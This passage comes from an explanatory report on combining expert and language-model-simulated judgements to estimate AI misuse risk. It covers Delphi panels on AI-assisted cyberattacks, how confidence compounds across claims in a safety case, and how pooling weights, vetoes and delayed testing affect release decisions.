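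3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates. Nobody has to change their mind or agree with the others.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates.

An estimate consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies in the range. Asking for them in this order helps reduce overconfidence.

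The researchers use medians in the discussion step so that one extreme answer doesn't distort the summary. If eight experts expect 100 attacks a year and a ninth expects 10,000, the median is 100 but the average is 1,200.

The final result comes from a simulation rather than from medians. A computer picks one expert at random, with an equal chance for each, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's answers, and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times. The results form a linear pool of the experts' views about total damage, with equal weights.

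Drawing every value from the same expert avoids combinations that nobody believes. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with an 80% success rate, and another expects 100 attacks with an 8% success rate. Both expect eight successes. Averaging the two quantities separately would give 55 attacks with a 44% success rate, or about 24 successes.

A median would also be a poor summary of the final result, because a small chance of enormous damage can account for most of the expected damage. When the same team ran a human panel on ransomware, the average of its estimates of total risk was higher than at least three quarters of them. But keeping the extreme estimates can let one expert largely determine the average. In the example with nine experts, the one who expects 10,000 attacks accounts for 93% of the final average.

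### Human and simulated experts on ransomware

Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack but used a human panel for only one, ransomware against small firms. They invited 43 security specialists, and nine accepted. The organisers asked each expert to estimate the risk model's ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which meant about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. They defined each level by the hardest hacking-benchmark task the AI could reliably solve. Experts had to imagine a criminal group with such an AI and estimate, for example, the group's chance of running malware on a firm's computers. Completing one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

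The researchers also tested one of the specialists who checked their starting figures for attacks without AI. They altered three of the twelve probabilities he was reviewing, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned him that some values might be false. He objected to all three, though not always strongly. When they raised one from 70% to 90%, he wrote only that the estimates felt a little high. Three altered figures are too few to measure his competence, and the warning made them easier to spot, but other organisers could easily repeat the test with more questions.

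For the other eight types of attack, the team relied on the five simulated experts mentioned earlier, all played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts also made the ransomware estimates, so the researchers could compare them with the human panel. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%.

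Gaps of that size compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated figures for attackers, attacks per attacker and damage per attack were each 70% lower than the human ones, total damage would be $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of the human estimate. In the study itself, the two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Nobody has observed the true answer, so we can't tell from this comparison which group was closer.

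Another problem was that, for two types of attack, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would reduce the expected damage. This was partly because their ranges were sometimes narrower and more symmetrical than those in the starting figures. Removing the possibility of very high damage lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

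### Language models as Delphi panellists

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels of five experts, all played by one language model, on questions with known answers. They gave each panel the scores of various AI agents on a hacking benchmark and asked it to estimate one score they had left out. On three benchmarks, panels simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

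When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the models' predictions lost most of their accuracy. The models were therefore using what they knew about particular AI systems, as a human expert would. They could also have remembered some published scores, but two of the three benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. A bigger limitation is that predicting a benchmark score is different from predicting what criminals will do, and easier.

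Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two groups of security experts had estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malicious software, and the groups' answers differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by only 5 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. On the ransomware questions, both models were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the number of attackers or attacks. Opus 4.1 expected larger increases than the humans at high levels of AI ability, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had given lower figures in Murray and colleagues' own comparison. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the model and the set-up, so an organiser can't correct for it by always adjusting simulated estimates upwards. (Fritz is also a co-author of the ransomware study, so the two papers are not entirely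 independent.)

One disagreement came from the wording of a question. Both models' estimates of the ransom were below the starting figure for attacks without AI, which made little sense. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. The human expert in the ransomware study whose figure was three times too low might have made the same calculation, though this is only a guess.

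An organiser can easily repeat a simulated panel in this way, whereas repeating a human panel would have taken more of the experts' time. But a simulated panel contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to. Different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round and by only 0.5 points after reading a summary of each other's answers. Different models playing the same expert still differed by 4.4 points. If a panel's members are half a point apart and their average is wrong by ten points, they are all making nearly the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models.

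### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to weapons development. They divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical, affordable precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

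Each expert rated the severity only of risks they had expertise in, which seems to have affected the results. Overreliance on AI came 20th in these ratings, but eighth when everybody could vote on which three risks worried them most. The two questions were different, so the gap may not be entirely due to who answered.

The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating of a group's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference comes from the scale itself, because a median of five requires at least half the experts to have answered five, while a panel that disagrees widely will usually have a median near the middle.

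Agreement in the final ratings doesn't show that agreement grew over the three rounds, because the experts may have agreed from the start. To find out, one would have to compare the spread of answers in each round. Even if the spread narrowed, that wouldn't show whether the experts moved towards the group's answer because they had learned something or because they didn't want to stand out.

The study can help a government decide which risks to work on first, but it doesn't provide a probability of harm for any particular model. Readers also can't add up its results. The researchers warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for a combined probability. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe only if they were independent. The highest single risk in the study was 21.5%, so the combined figure could be anywhere from 21.5%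 to near certainty, depending on how the risks overlap.

### Joining claims in a safety case

The same problem of overlap affects a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, made of claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one about hacking. The safety case's main claim is that releasing the system would not pose an unacceptable risk. This depends on the claims that the system would not make attackers who use known methods more dangerous and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Those two claims depend on further claims and evidence.

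Suppose a company argues that it would stop any criminal who used its model for a large attack. Three claims all have to be true: that its monitoring software would detect the misuse (95% probable), that staff would recognise the alert as serious (90%), and that executives would shut the system down (85%). If the claims are independent, all three are true with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 73\%.$$

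If the claims aren't independent, the combined probability depends on how their failures overlap. If no two claims could fail together, the chances of failure would add up to 5% + 10% + 15% = 30%, leaving 70%. If the software and staff could fail only when the executives would fail too, the combined probability would be 85%. An organiser who knows nothing about the overlap can still rely on 70% as the minimum, provided the three original numbers are right.

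Overlap helps here because one underlying weakness does less damage than three separate ones. But it makes safeguards that back each other up less reliable. If either of two safeguards would stop an attack and each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

Long arguments require very high confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues calculated this for a small, seven-part fragment of the hacking case, both by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts. With either method, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. A judge who is right that often makes about one mistake in 140 claims, so checking whether the confidence was justified would take many hundreds of settled questions. The researchers expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially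 for claims about the future. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

A developer can also weaken the main claim. "The model poses no cyber risk" is hard to support, while "the chance of damage above $1 billion is at most 2%" might be easier. But then somebody has to decide whether a 2% chance is acceptable.

The three claims about stopping a criminal also need different judges. An evaluator who attacks the monitoring software can estimate how often it misses something, and unannounced drills can show how staff respond to alerts. Neither method reveals much about whether executives would switch off a product that earns most of the company's income. The executives know their own intentions, but they gain from seeming willing to act and may not know how they would behave under pressure. A better judge might be someone who has studied which people have the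 authority to order a shutdown, what the company has promised its customers, and what it did the last time safety was expensive. If the organiser instead accepted a software engineer's guess that executives would act 98% of the time, the combined probability would rise from 73% to 84%.

This mistake would be easy to make if each judge had a single weight for the whole safety case, since the engineer may deserve most of the weight on the first claim but hardly any on the third.

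### The weight at which a decision flips

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 if it goes well and a net loss of 20 if it causes serious harm. If the probability of harm is $p$, the release is worthwhile on average when

$$(1-p) > 20p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

The developer puts the probability of harm at 2%, and an external evaluator puts it at 10%. In a linear pool that gives the developer a weight of $w$ and the evaluator $1 - w$, the combined probability is $10\% - 8w\%$, which is below 4.8% only if $w$ is more than about 65%. The organiser doesn't need an exact weight for each judge, only a reason to think that the developer's weight should be above or below 65%.

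For any threshold $t$ between the developer's probability $p_D$ and the evaluator's higher probability $p_E$, the decision flips at

$$w^* = \frac{p_E - t}{p_E - p_D}.$$

The same calculation works for the logarithmic pool if log-odds replace the probabilities. The table shows how much weight the developer must be given to justify a release at each level of potential harm.

| Harm costs this many times the benefit | Release if probability of harm is below | Developer's weight in a linear pool | Developer's weight in a logarithmic pool |
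|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | More than 11% | More than 6% |
| 15 | 6.3% | More than 47% | More than 30% |
| 20 | 4.8% | More than 65% | More than 47% |
| 30 | 3.2% | More than 85% | More than 71% |
| 50 | 2.0% | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

If the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit, even the developer's estimate of the risk is slightly too high to justify a release, so the weights don't change the decision. If the harm would be less than nine times as large, even the evaluator's estimate justifies a release. The weights matter only between these two ratios, and there a disagreement about how much to trust the developer and the evaluator may matter less than a disagreement about how bad the harm would be.

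The choice of pooling formula can also change the decision. Suppose the harm would be 20 times as large as the benefit and the judges have equal weights. If the linear pool gives a 6% probability of harm and the logarithmic pool gives 4.5%, the system would be released only under the logarithmic pool. The organiser should therefore choose the formula before seeing the estimates, based on whether the judges share basic assumptions.

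To justify a release under the linear pool, the organiser would have to give the developer 65% of the weight, nearly twice the evaluator's share. Starting from equal weights, that would take good evidence that the developer is better at answering this particular question. Such evidence might exist if the judges disagreed about what an unreleased version of the model can do. It would be much harder to find if they disagreed about whether criminals would succeed with the model, or whether a safeguard was switched on, because developers have no special knowledge of criminals and have sometimes been wrong about their own safeguards. In those cases the linear pool doesn't justify a release. If the harm were only ten times as large as the benefit, though, the developer would need just 11% of the weight, and the organiser would have to distrust the developer almost completely to refuse.

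Changing the weight is a poor way to deal with an estimate the organiser believes is slanted. If the organiser thinks the developer's honest estimate would be 4%, it makes more sense to use 4% and then consider the weights. The developer would then need 87% of the weight instead of 65%.

### Vetoes

Averaging can hide a warning when only one judge has found a problem. If four judges put the probability of harm at 1% and a fifth puts it at 15%, the average is 3.8%, which is low enough to release the model in the example above. One alternative is to let any qualified judge block a release. In the earlier example, the evaluator who said 10% could then stop the release, whatever weight the developer had.

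If any judge can veto a release, each added judge makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose five judges with independent errors each miss 30% of unsafe models and object to 10% of safe ones. One model in ten is unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model does 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The last column counts both the harm from unsafe releases and the benefits lost by blocking safe ones.

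| Objections needed to block a release | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.2% | 0.37 |
| Two | 8% | 3% | 0.13 |
| Three | 0.9% | 16% | 0.33 |

A single-judge veto does slightly worse here than a majority vote, and requiring two objections does much better than either. The veto would be the best of the three only if the harm were more than about 100 times the benefit, or if more than about 37% of models were unsafe. A ratio above 100 is plausible for the worst dangers, such as a pandemic, so it may be reasonable to allow vetoes for claims about those dangers and use averages for the rest.

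These figures are for judges with equally good evidence. If only one judge has had access to a dangerous part of the system, requiring a second objection could mean ignoring the only useful warning. The organiser can reduce this risk by asking any judge who objects to give reasons that the others can check.

A veto makes it harder for a developer to dilute a warning, because adding consultants can lower an average but can't cancel an objection. However, it also gives the developer a stronger reason to keep strict judges off the panel, and anyone with a veto may be pressured to use it or withhold it. Somebody also has to decide who counts as qualified. A veto that applies only to claims within a judge's competence would let a virologist block a release over a biological danger, but not over doubts that the executives would shut the system down.

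### Delay

The organiser can also postpone the decision and pay for a better test. Suppose a test could reveal for certain whether the model would cause serious harm. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 10% would refuse to release the model today, and refusing is worth 0. With the test, they would release the model if it proved safe, a result they expect 90% of the time. Releasing a safe model is worth 1, so the test is worth 0.90 to them.

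The developer, whose estimate is 2%, would release the model now and expect an average gain of $0.98 - 20 \times 0.02 = 0.58$. With the test, it would expect 0.98, so the test is worth 0.40. Both judges should therefore accept a delay that reduces the benefit of a safe release by less than 40%, even if they disagree about whom to believe. In general, a perfect test is worth the smaller of $20p$ and $1-p$. This value is highest when $p$ is about 4.8%, where releasing and not releasing without the test have equal expected value.

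Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the organiser gives the judges equal weights in a linear pool, which puts the probability of harm at 6%. If a test misses 30% of dangers and wrongly fails 5% of safe models, a pass would lower the probability of harm to about 2%, and the test would be worth about 0.53. If it missed 75% of dangers instead, a pass would lower the probability only to about 4.8%. The organiser would then refuse to release the model whatever the result, so waiting for the test would achieve nothing.

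If there is money for only one test, it should examine the part of the argument that most affects the decision. In the example about stopping a criminal, proving that the monitoring software works would raise the combined probability from 73% to 77%, while proving that executives would shut the system down would raise it to 86%. A realistic drill for the executives might therefore be more useful than another software test, although it would be hard to prove how they would behave in a real crisis. Murray and colleagues suggest identifying the quantity whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk, and the expert disagreements that most affect the total. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should consider how likely each doubt is to be justified and how much effort it would take to resolve.

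Delay also hurts people outside the company, since customers have to wait for a useful product and defenders may go without a tool that would help them protect their networks. A less careful competitor may release a similar model first, in which case the delay prevents little harm. If the developer changes the model while waiting for the test result, the result can also stop applying to the current version.

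There may be no decisive test for the largest dangers. The laboratory trial of novices narrowed forecasters' disagreement about a catastrophic outbreak but didn't end it, because they still had to use their judgement to estimate the probability of the later steps.
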